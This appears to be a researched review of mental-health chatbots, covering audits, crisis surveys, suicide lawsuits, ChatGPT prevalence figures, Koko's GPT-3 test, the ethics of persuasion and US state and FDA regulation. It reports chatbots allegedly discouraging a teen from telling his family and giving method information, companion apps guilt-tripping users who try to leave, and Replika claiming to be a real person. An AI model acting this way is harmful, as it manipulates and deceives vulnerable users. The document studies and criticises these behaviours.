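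*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports that chatbots often amplified the psychological vulnerabilities of simulated users across 810 conversations. Such results are hard to compare because each team chooses its own users, behaviours and grading rules. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that the field has lacked a shared set of crisis categories, and they propose six.

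All these tests measure chatbots' replies, not whether those replies harm users. A real user may ignore a bad reply or act on it, and may have months of earlier conversations that change how the chatbot responds. Many tests start a new conversation for each question, although replies tend to get worse as a conversation goes on. Of the 29 studies of mental health support in Diel and colleagues' review, 18 tested replies to invented cases and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots.

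### What do people in crisis report?

Most of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey of AI use in a crisis thought the chatbot had helped, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they remembered best. The crisis most often followed a conflict or loss involving someone close to them. After talking to the chatbot, 60% did something known to help in a crisis. About a fifth used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, another fifth sought professional care, and slightly fewer talked to a friend or relative. One person called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" that got them through the night until they could phone their therapist.

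Nobody reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person became frustrated because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep. Tests of chatbots usually count a referral as a good reply, but these accounts suggest that a phone number alone may do little. Ajmani and colleagues recommend preparing people to accept help, for instance by asking who they could talk to tomorrow or practising what they might say. Helplines reduce immediate risk for people who call, and the survey isn't evidence against them. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts, so many may not have felt they needed a helpline.

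The survey can't show how often chatbots help in a crisis. The researchers recruited people through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, so they reached people who were already interested in getting help. They also relied on participants' memories and did not see the conversations. Most importantly, anyone who had died after talking to a chatbot could not take part. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because families sue only when something has gone terribly wrong.

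People who need professional care may put off seeking it because they have a chatbot. A small trial described by Cavalera and colleagues suggests that this isn't inevitable. Among its 60 participants, 93% of the chatbot group entered care within three months, compared with 70% of a waitlist group. A chatbot designed to encourage treatment may be less likely to delay care than a companion designed to keep people talking.

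### What have the lawsuits established?

The two best-known cases involve teenagers who died by suicide, and neither has established that a chatbot caused a death. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February at age 14. Her complaint alleges that he became dependent on chatbots that posed as romantic partners and a therapist, and that one of them urged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died.

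In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a judge must assume the facts in the complaint are true, so she ruled only on whether the claims were legally possible. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and this one meant that no jury would hear the evidence.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died that April. According to their complaint, Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. They allege that it discouraged him from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, and offered to help write a farewell note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

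In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had violated its terms of use by getting around safeguards, and that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT. No court had ruled on the disputed facts at that time.

Both sides' claims about the transcript could be true. ChatGPT might have recommended help 100 times and still given dangerous replies in between, and one such reply may matter more than many referrals. The transcript can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. A trial would be more informative than a complaint because courts can weigh that question using medical records and witnesses.

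Lawsuits making similar allegations have continued to arrive. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who says the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

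The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Many families never see the conversations or never sue, while publicity can lead others to look for a chatbot's role in a death. Press reports have similar problems. Hudon, who reviewed reported cases of psychosis, self-harm and suicide linked to chatbots, notes that most come from journalists rather than verified clinical data.

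### How often do people get worse in trials?

Some people get worse during any treatment, so a chatbot's harm has to be judged by whether more people get worse with it than without it. The closest available figures cover mental health apps in general. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that 6.7% of app users deteriorated, based on 13 groups of users. Their odds of deteriorating were 0.79 times those of the comparison groups. For example, if 8.3% of people without an app got worse, the same ratio would mean 6.7% of people with one did. The 95% interval, from 0.62 to 1.01, just includes 1, which would mean no difference. The apps may therefore not have protected anyone, but there is no sign that they made more people worse.

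Other treatments have similar rates. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* combined data on 3,805 people and found that 5.8% of those who used an online CBT programme without a therapist got clearly worse, a lower rate than in the comparison groups. *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Web-Based and Mobile Interventions* cites estimates of 5% to 10% for in-person therapy.

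A harm count can look alarming without a comparison group. In the trial described in *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, 22.7% of app users reported suicidal thoughts at follow-up, as did 24.4% of people without the app. This comparison is uncertain because only 40% of the app group and 59% of the other group provided these data, and people who were doing badly may have been less likely to respond.

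The figures on deterioration are less reassuring than they look. Only 55 of the 171 app trials in the 2024 review reported adverse events, and those that did often gave too little detail to judge the risk. Most of the apps were also very different from an LLM that will discuss any topic at any hour.

Trials are also too small to detect rare harms. If each user has a probability p of serious harm, the chance that none of n users is seriously harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases. A trial in which none of 300 chatbot users was seriously harmed could therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 users.

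### What do OpenAI's figures show?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applies the first two percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which gives 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

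These counts are uncertain because software, not clinicians, identified the conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one user in every 1,000, those errors alone would add 800,000 people to the count. The software will also miss users who only hint at what they intend.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show how many crises ChatGPT had caused. Suppose that 8 million of the 800 million users, or 1%, are in a suicidal crisis in a given week, and that 15% of them tell ChatGPT. OpenAI would then count 1.2 million people. In the invented scenarios below, that count is the same whether ChatGPT has no effect, causes crises or prevents them:

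| Effect of ChatGPT | Crises without ChatGPT | Crises with ChatGPT | People OpenAI would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 million | 8.0 million | 1.2 million |
| Causes 800,000 crises | 7.2 million | 8.0 million | 1.2 million |
| Prevents 800,000 crises | 8.8 million | 8.0 million | 1.2 million |

OpenAI can observe only the last column. To choose between the rows, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT.

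The figures can't rule out serious harm either. If ChatGPT pushed one user in every 100,000 into a suicidal crisis each week, it would harm 8,000 people a week. Even if every one of them told ChatGPT, the share that OpenAI reports would rise only from 0.150% to 0.151%, too little to notice. Over a year, a harm this rare could affect hundreds of thousands of people.

Other estimates of frequency have the same gap. Sharma and colleagues counted risky Claude conversations but could rarely see what users did next. Diel and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence on chatbots. That figure depends heavily on the threshold used in an unvalidated questionnaire.

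Companies could produce better evidence without exposing anyone to a chatbot they believe is dangerous. When they introduce a new safeguard, they could give it to randomly chosen users a few weeks before everyone else, then compare how many people in each group later show signs of a crisis. With hundreds of millions of users, this comparison could detect effects that no clinical trial could. It would still miss people who stopped using the chatbot, so researchers would also need health records from users who agreed to share them.

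## When is changing a user's mind legitimate?

Therapists try to change how their clients think, teachers change what students believe, and friends talk each other out of bad decisions. Few people object to any of this, so it is not wrong in itself for a chatbot to try to change its user's mind. It is harder to say which ways of doing so are acceptable and who has to agree to them.

Writers on chatbot ethics have said less about when it is legitimate to change a user's mind than about privacy. Rahsepar Meadi (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, reviewed 101 articles on AI in the role of a therapist. Of these, 62 discussed privacy, but only 12 discussed autonomy, people's ability to run their lives by their own judgement.

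### Persuasion, influence and manipulation

*Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes rational persuasion as influence through "reason, evidence, and sound argument". DebunkBot attempts this when it responds to the evidence behind a user's conspiracy theory. The user can check its claims and reject the argument if they are wrong.

Non-rational influence changes a mental state without offering a reason. When a therapy chatbot guides a panicking user through slow breathing, her fear may ease even though the chatbot gives her no argument that she is safe. This does not work against her judgement, and the exercise will still help if she understands exactly what it does.

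Manipulation works against the user's judgement. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) counts a reply as manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way that damages their decision-making. For example, a companion chatbot might tell a user that it needs her and beg her not to log off. It has no such need, and the message works by making her feel guilty.

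Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* defines it as hidden, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail, which people often notice. The companion chatbot's begging is obvious, so a definition limited to hidden influence could miss it.

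They also disagree about intention. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks they shouldn't. A con man who wins a widow's trust, for example, knows that she shouldn't trust him. An LLM probably has no such intentions, and its developers may never have seen the reply. The 2024 definition avoids this problem by judging the reply and its likely effect. That seems better for chatbots, because the user feels just as guilty whether or not anyone intended it.

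In practice the categories mix. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* gives the example of a fitness coach who argues for exercise by citing proven health benefits. The same coach might also play on a client's embarrassment about his weight. A chatbot can manipulate a user even with a purely factual argument if it leaves out facts that it has reason to think would change the user's mind.

### Which conditions should influence meet?

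The most obvious condition is that the user consents to the chatbot's aim. A company that copied Velez and colleagues' campaign by arguing against its users' political views without telling them would wrong those users even if every argument were sound. But consent isn't always necessary. Someone who asks an assistant at 2 a.m. to polish a furious resignation letter hasn't agreed to let it calm her down, but the assistant may reasonably suggest waiting until morning because she can see what it is doing and ignore it.

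The case for asking users for consent first is stronger when the influence lasts longer or is harder to notice. Asking doesn't necessarily make the chatbot ineffective, since Costello, Pennycook and Rand's chatbot still weakened conspiracy beliefs when people knew what it was meant to do.

A chatbot that tries to change a user's mind should serve a goal the user would stand by on reflection. A goal the user already holds is not enough, since a woman with anorexia may sincerely want to eat less and ask a chatbot to keep her motivated. Sometimes the chatbot should frustrate what the user wants. Suppose a man asks a chatbot one calm afternoon to talk him out of texting his ex-wife. If he asks for help with the text at midnight, the chatbot should remind him of his earlier request. What users would endorse on reflection is harder to discover than what they want now, and developers may substitute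 their own opinions for it.

To be honest about what they are, chatbots can't pose as people, with harmless exceptions such as a trial whose volunteers agree not to learn until the end whether they were texting a machine. But a chatbot can mislead people even when it is accurately labeled. Replika's homepage calls it an AI companion. When Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) tried it for about two weeks in 2023, one of their chatbots wrote "We are a real person in your phone", then conceded that it was a digital being but claimed to have emotions. The label also doesn't tell users that some of the chatbot's affection is advertising. The researchers describe choosing a "regular" selfie from the chatbot and getting a blurred "romantic" one, with a prompt to pay for an upgrade.

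Another test is whether users would accept the method if someone explained it to them. CBT exercises pass easily, since therapists routinely explain them. A guilt trip usually fails, because "I'll be lonely without you" stops working once the user learns that its purpose is to increase usage. This test rules out more of the clearly wrong cases than the others do, but not all of them. A user with very low self-esteem might welcome a chatbot that insults her until she loses weight. Companies may also overestimate what their users would accept, though they could check by explaining the method to some users and asking.

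Being free to stop using a chatbot protects people from pressure that builds up over months, but it does little against a single harmful conversation. A man can delete an app after ten minutes and still believe what it told him about his wife. Staff should also sometimes contact a user who has left. Few people would object to a phone call if someone typed that he had taken an overdose and then closed the app.

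None of these conditions is enough alone. Most have fairly narrow exceptions for influence that is slight and open, an agreement the user made earlier, or serious danger, but not for a company's wish to keep people on its app.

### What did Koko's users know?

Koko is a free online service where people post about their problems and other users send supportive replies. In October 2022, it let these helpers draft replies with GPT-3, an LLM that predates ChatGPT. Helpers could edit, send or reject each draft. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test involved about 4,000 people, that helpers sent about 30,000 AI-assisted messages, and that Koko ended the test after a few days.

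Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter in January 2023 that users had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones and that response times had halved. He added that the approach stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress and told them afterwards.

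Morris said they had misunderstood, and that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said Koko had explained the feature when users joined, and that each message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". The Conversation reported that users got AI advice "unknowingly", which is too strong if his account is right. But the note didn't explain what Koko Bot was or how much of the message it had written.

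Morris also called the feature "opt-in", according to Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*. The term seems to apply to the helpers, who could choose whether to use it. In NBC News's *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), he acknowledged that recipients could opt out only by not reading the message.

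No ethics board had reviewed the test, and Morris told New Scientist that it was exempt from informed consent. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone trying something outside standard care should "overly disclose" it, because people seeking support are vulnerable. Morris later told NBC News that Koko was looking into outside review of product changes.

Koko met several of the conditions. Its users wanted support, a person approved every message, and anyone could stop reading. But it failed on consent and honesty, which mattered because people went to Koko for kind words from another person. A helper wouldn't need to disclose using a spellchecker, since the words would still be their own. Koko could easily have met the objection by explaining plainly how replies were written and letting users choose human-only replies.

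The high ratings don't change this, and they are weak evidence anyway. Morris had no official data to share, and helpers chose when to use GPT-3, so they may have used it for the easier posts.

Koko later studied whether a short online programme would help at-risk young people more than a referral to a crisis line. Malwarebytes' *"Just awful" experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023) criticises the study for seeking consent through a privacy policy and terms of service. Someone in crisis who taps "agree" to get help is probably not deciding whether to take part in research.

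### What happens when users say goodbye?

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers independently classified all 200 replies collected from each app.

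| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In 13%, the chatbot acted as if the user couldn't go without its permission, for example by grabbing the user's arm.

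Most conversations never reach this point because users often leave without saying goodbye. In two of the three sets of conversations the researchers checked, only about 12% included a goodbye. If that rate held for the five apps, about 4% of conversations would include a manipulative farewell (0.12 × 0.374). The figure would be higher for the most engaged users, who said goodbye more than half the time in some of the data.

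The audit doesn't show that the companies wanted these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a jealous reply may simply have been part of a character's role. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the behaviour came from training or instructions, or was accidental. But Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users leave without such replies.

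To test whether such replies work, researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, told them to say goodbye, and randomly assigned them one of six responses. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The widely quoted 14-fold increase comes from this comparison and amounts to about three more messages and 80 more seconds. Participants also said goodbye because they were told to, so they may not have needed to leave.

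Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a follow-up experiment, the "one more thing" reply made people more curious than a neutral one did (68 against 52 out of 100 after a 15-minute chat), but no more likely to think they would enjoy continuing. The researchers also read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving.

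This case formally meets two of the conditions, because the participants knew they were talking to an AI and a prominent button let them end the conversation. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria, who studies manipulative chatbot design, says that very few users are unaware that they are talking to an AI, but that knowing this doesn't change how their brains respond. Reminders that a companion is a machine therefore probably offer little protection here.

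The problem is the method, because a chatbot that says "Before you go" when it has nothing to tell the user is tricking her. The phrase would be acceptable if the chatbot then reminded her to take her tablets, as she had asked it to.

Users' annoyance won't necessarily stop companies from using such tricks. In another experiment, people rated their intention to quit the app at 74 out of 100 after reading a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, 46 after a neutral reply, and 43 after a "one more thing" reply. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advised companies to think about dropping these tactics, or "maybe only using some of them". That may be sound business advice, but the safest tactics for a company are the ones users resent least, and here those included "one more thing", the most effective tactic.

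These results don't show that companions are addictive. De Freitas himself cites a follow-up to the three-week trial comparing a companion with word games, which found the word games more habit-forming four weeks after the trial ended. Long-term users may still find leaving difficult for other reasons. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion, and suggests giving the companion's story a happy ending to make leaving less distressing. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which is about teenagers, recommends that companions let conversations end naturally and never express jealousy or neediness when a user leaves.

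### Is simulated empathy a deception?

Some critics object to simulated empathy even when the chatbot doesn't pressure users. One argument draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes making a claim as a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. A therapist who tells a client "you're being unfair to yourself" takes on a commitment to defend the remark or withdraw it if the client asks why. A chatbot can produce a defence too, but on this view it makes no such commitment, so nobody is committed to what it tells the user.

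*A Critical Discussion of Strategies and Ramifications of Implementing Conversational Agents* (Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) cites a related argument by Sedlakova and Trachsel, who place chatbots somewhere between moral agents and tools and warn that users may imagine a close relationship with them. Herbener and colleagues add that it isn't rational to trust a chatbot to care whether a patient gets better, because it doesn't care about anything. Patients can reasonably expect only reliability from it, as they would from a thermometer.

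Monti and colleagues go further and call the effect dehumanising. They argue that companion chatbots invite people to give care and attention where receiving any in return is "structurally impossible". After Replika produced messages about its insecurities, one of the researchers wondered in her notes whether she had become its therapist. The evidence is three academics' notes on using a free app in 2023, which can't show how ordinary users feel. But the argument rests mainly on the claim that a chatbot can't return care, and more data on users wouldn't settle that.

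Diaries and self-help books can help people without understanding them, and nobody calls them deceptive. This is a good answer to the claim that help requires understanding. The comparison also suggests a way to deal with a chatbot's missing commitment. Users can test its advice against their own experience or discuss it with a friend, as they can with advice from a book.

But a diary can't reply to its writer or say that it missed them. The comparison is therefore a much better defense of a therapy chatbot that asks useful questions than of a companion that professes love. Novels may be a closer parallel for companions, since readers grieve for characters they know are invented, but a novel can't answer a reader personally or ask her to stay.

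Telling users that they are talking to a machine may even help. Herbener and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which people who believed they were talking to a computer felt less fear and showed more sadness than those who believed a person was involved. Someone who fears being judged may open up because no person is listening.

A chatbot's inability to judge people also limits how much it can help someone who fears judgment. In what psychotherapists call a corrective emotional experience, a client expects contempt, receives warmth and learns that the fear was exaggerated. Warmth from something that can't judge anyone doesn't test the fear. Herbener and colleagues suggest using chatbots to help such people reach human care, which makes good use of the chatbot's inability to judge without treating it as a replacement for a therapist.

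### What if the user's judgement is impaired?

All five conditions rely on the user's judgement, which illness can distort. A man in a manic episode might ask a chatbot to build up his confidence so that he can sell his house to fund an invention. He consents to the aim, cares passionately about the goal, knows that he is talking to a machine, would approve of its methods and can leave whenever he likes. A chatbot that encouraged him would meet every condition but could still ruin him.

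One answer is to give more weight to what he decides when he is well. He could tell the chatbot in advance to suggest phoning his sister if he starts writing all night. This respects his judgement by relying on it when it is most dependable. The approach doesn't help someone who has never been ill, and a general-purpose assistant may not detect the change.

The opposite danger is paternalism, overriding people's choices for their own good. A diagnosis doesn't remove someone's ability to decide, and most people with depression can judge whether they want to talk to a chatbot. Keeping chatbots from them could take away the only help they are willing to use. Herbener and colleagues oppose replacing therapists with chatbots while other options exist, but accept that a chatbot may sometimes be the best or only choice.

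A debunking chatbot can also be paternalistic in how it argues, for example by hiding an awkward fact to steer the user to the right conclusion. It should concede the points that conspiracy theorists get right, even if that persuades fewer people.

The amount of interference should depend on how great the danger is and how impaired the person seems. Rahsepar Meadi lists daily time limits and prompts to do something offline as proposed remedies for overuse. A time limit is hardly paternalistic if users set it themselves, and mildly paternalistic if the company imposes it. Contacting a user's family against the user's wishes is far more serious, and if the user is an adult, it requires evidence of immediate danger.

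Adults can justifiably step in sooner when the user is a child. When researchers simulated crises in Sonar and Alongside, two chatbots that schools provide, a real person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* rates both as less risky than typical consumer apps, partly because of how they involve people. But many young people confide in a chatbot to keep something private, and a call home may lead them to stop confiding in it. The school can at least tell students before their first conversation what it will pass on and to whom.

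## What does the law allow?

A company can usually sell a chatbot that comforts people, but in a growing number of places it can't call that chatbot a therapist or sell it as a treatment for depression. Laws and regulations cover the practice of therapy, claims to be a therapist, chatbots that count as medical devices, and the relationship between a companion chatbot and its user.

### Who may offer therapy?

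The best-known law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, enacted in August 2025. It prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as any service provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

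Therapists can use AI to schedule appointments or prepare notes, but the act also bars them from letting it make treatment decisions, "detect emotions or mental states" or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. So an Illinois therapist apparently couldn't ask a client to practise with a chatbot like Therabot between sessions.

It is less clear which other chatbots the act covers. It exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so it probably doesn't cover an app that teaches breathing exercises. It probably doesn't cover ChatGPT either, even if a user discusses his depression with it at length, because OpenAI doesn't offer it as therapy.

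The act has no exemption for research, so anyone who repeated the Therabot trial in Illinois might be breaking the law. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited research exemption.

Nebraska, Maine and Vermont passed similar laws in 2026. Maine also reserves therapy for licensed professionals, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) bars companies from offering mental health services unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. It also lets private parties sue.

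Rhode Island started from the Illinois model but loosened it. The Senate version of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) exempts approved research and tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. It also lets a therapist use AI that talks to an existing patient, if the patient consents and the therapist oversees its use.

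The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies to state or imply that an AI system is a therapist or can provide professional mental health care. It also forbids them to offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it, so a therapy chatbot with a clear disclaimer could still be illegal. The law has an exception for self-help, but as worded it protects only advertisements and statements about self-help products, not the products themselves.

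Nevada's law sets a maximum penalty of $15,000 per violation. It also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. This could affect the chatbots some schools provide.

### Who may claim to be a therapist?

Tennessee forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (LexBlog, 2026). Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $5,000, and individuals can sue. A company can still offer a chatbot that delivers CBT exercises, as long as it doesn't present the chatbot as a qualified professional or as able to act as one.

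The bill's sponsor, Senator Page Walley, said it was meant to clarify that only humans can act as mental health professionals. Senator Bo Watson worried that the words "develops or deploys" could make a developer liable separately from the company that offers the chatbot to the public, and argued that the bill could stifle innovation.

According to Hooper Lundy, Nebraska's 2026 law also requires a conversational AI service to tell users that it is AI and prohibits it from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care.

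The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) prohibits a chatbot's advertising and replies from implying that the service is equivalent to a licensed therapist's, or that users' data has protection comparable to therapist–client confidentiality. Users could easily make the second mistake, since a conversation can feel like therapy without having the same legal protection.

Colorado also limits therapists' use of AI. A chatbot can talk therapeutically with their clients only if the therapist takes part in real time. The law exempts wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat mental disorders and that disclose they are no substitute for clinical care. A separate exemption for FDA-authorised products has the same two conditions so, oddly, it wouldn't cover a chatbot that the FDA had cleared to treat depression.

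States can also use older licensing laws against chatbot companies. PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI only therapy and tightens data broker rules* reports that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. It calls the suit the first known case of a state licensing authority using its professional practice law against an AI platform over a chatbot's conduct. Ruttenberg (2026), in *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, urges every other state to do the same.

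The suit raises the question of whether a company is responsible for what a character claims, which will also matter under the newer laws. Users create many of Character.AI's characters, and an LLM can make up credentials that aren't in its instructions. Colorado's law explicitly covers the outputs of an AI system. Nevada's covers statements that a company "knowingly" causes or programs a system to make, which may be harder to prove when the model wasn't instructed to make the claim.

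Some characters also suggest expertise without claiming a licence. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes one called "Psychologist", which presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening. A user might well take the name as a professional title.

### What does Utah allow?

Utah permits therapy chatbots and regulates how companies run them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have with a therapist. The law applies only if the company claims that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. Tools that provide only scripted output are exempt, so the original Woebot might not have been covered.

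The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. The company can't sell users' health information or what they type, and can share it only in limited cases, such as with a contractor that helps run the chatbot. It can't use their messages to choose which products to advertise to them. For example, if a user says she can't sleep, the company can't use that message to show her a mattress advertisement. The company may advertise the chatbot itself, and the chatbot may recommend a human therapist.

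Fines are up to $2,500 per violation. A separate section gives companies a defence against some claims under Utah's licensing law if they create and follow a suitable safety policy (Counsel Stack, *Utah § 58-60-118*). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the policy must describe how licensed professionals helped develop the chatbot and how the company regularly tests it.

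Utah's law protects privacy better than it ensures effectiveness. It doesn't require a trial showing that the chatbot relieves symptoms, so an ineffective one could comply.

### How many states ban AI therapy?

Published counts of state bans on AI therapy chatbots differ because writers use "ban" for different kinds of law. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to Illinois and Nevada, which acted in 2025. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists the same seven. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts only four prohibitions among six laws aimed at AI therapy. Moen, who writes for the maker of a wellness app, left out any law he couldn't read on an official site, and his six don't include Maine's or Colorado's.

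The laws themselves support a count of five states that forbid companies to offer AI therapy without a professional:

| State | Year | Does the law forbid companies to offer AI therapy without a professional? | Does it forbid them to present a chatbot as a therapist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Nevada | 2025 | Yes, if the system is specifically programmed for it | Yes |
| Maine | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
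| Rhode Island | 2026 | Yes, except for research and FDA-cleared tools | Yes |
| Vermont | 2026 | Yes, except for research | Yes |
| Colorado | 2026 | No | Yes |
| Nebraska | 2026 | No | Yes |
| Tennessee | 2026 | No | Yes |
| Utah | 2025 | No | No, but it sets conditions |

Colorado's new law doesn't stop a company with no therapists from offering a chatbot, though the state's older licensing rules might still apply to such a company. The bill as introduced would have made it unlawful for anyone but a regulated professional to offer psychotherapy to the public, but the final law doesn't contain that clause. The sponsor, Representative Gretchen Rydin, told Digital Health Insights that the law requires a licensed human to provide all psychotherapy, but that is true only of care provided by therapists.

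Even the start dates are uncertain. Becker's gives 1 January 2027 for Rhode Island's act, while Moen gives 22 June 2026. Moen's date fits the Senate text, under which the act would take effect on passage.

California has no such law, because its AI therapy bill was vetoed in 2026, according to Moen. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a different vetoed California bill, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act.

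### When is a chatbot a medical device?

Under US federal law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. The FDA judges intent mainly by the company's claims, though it can also consider the product's design. A company that advertises a chatbot for "unwinding after work" is making a wellness claim. If it advertises the same chatbot for treating anxiety disorder, the chatbot becomes a device and generally needs the FDA's authorisation before it goes on sale.

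The FDA revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products in January 2026. The guidance covers claims about stress management but excludes products that claim to help treat an anxiety disorder (Moen, 2026, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*). Companies therefore have a strong reason to word their claims carefully, since a few words can decide whether they have to submit evidence to the FDA.

The FDA had not authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition as of 29 September 2026, when Moen checked its list of 1,614 authorisations for devices that use AI. The FDA has cleared some software for psychiatric conditions. In July 2026, for example, it cleared Motivista for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but Motivista isn't a conversational AI, and patients use it alongside care from a clinician.

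On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to assess generative AI devices for mental health. The committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot for adults with depression, first as a prescription product and then in riskier versions, such as one available without a prescription. Members wanted good evidence of benefit before release, monitoring after release, and plans for users who become suicidal. They were more cautious about products for children and products used without a clinician. The committee only advises the FDA, so its views are not binding.

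In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The agency asked for views on how to assess risk, what evidence to require before sale and how to monitor devices afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments. Moen's tracker lists no public follow-up to the committee meeting, but it omits this paper, in which the FDA asks about several of the same problems. A discussion paper doesn't set rules, so companies still have no specific standard to meet.

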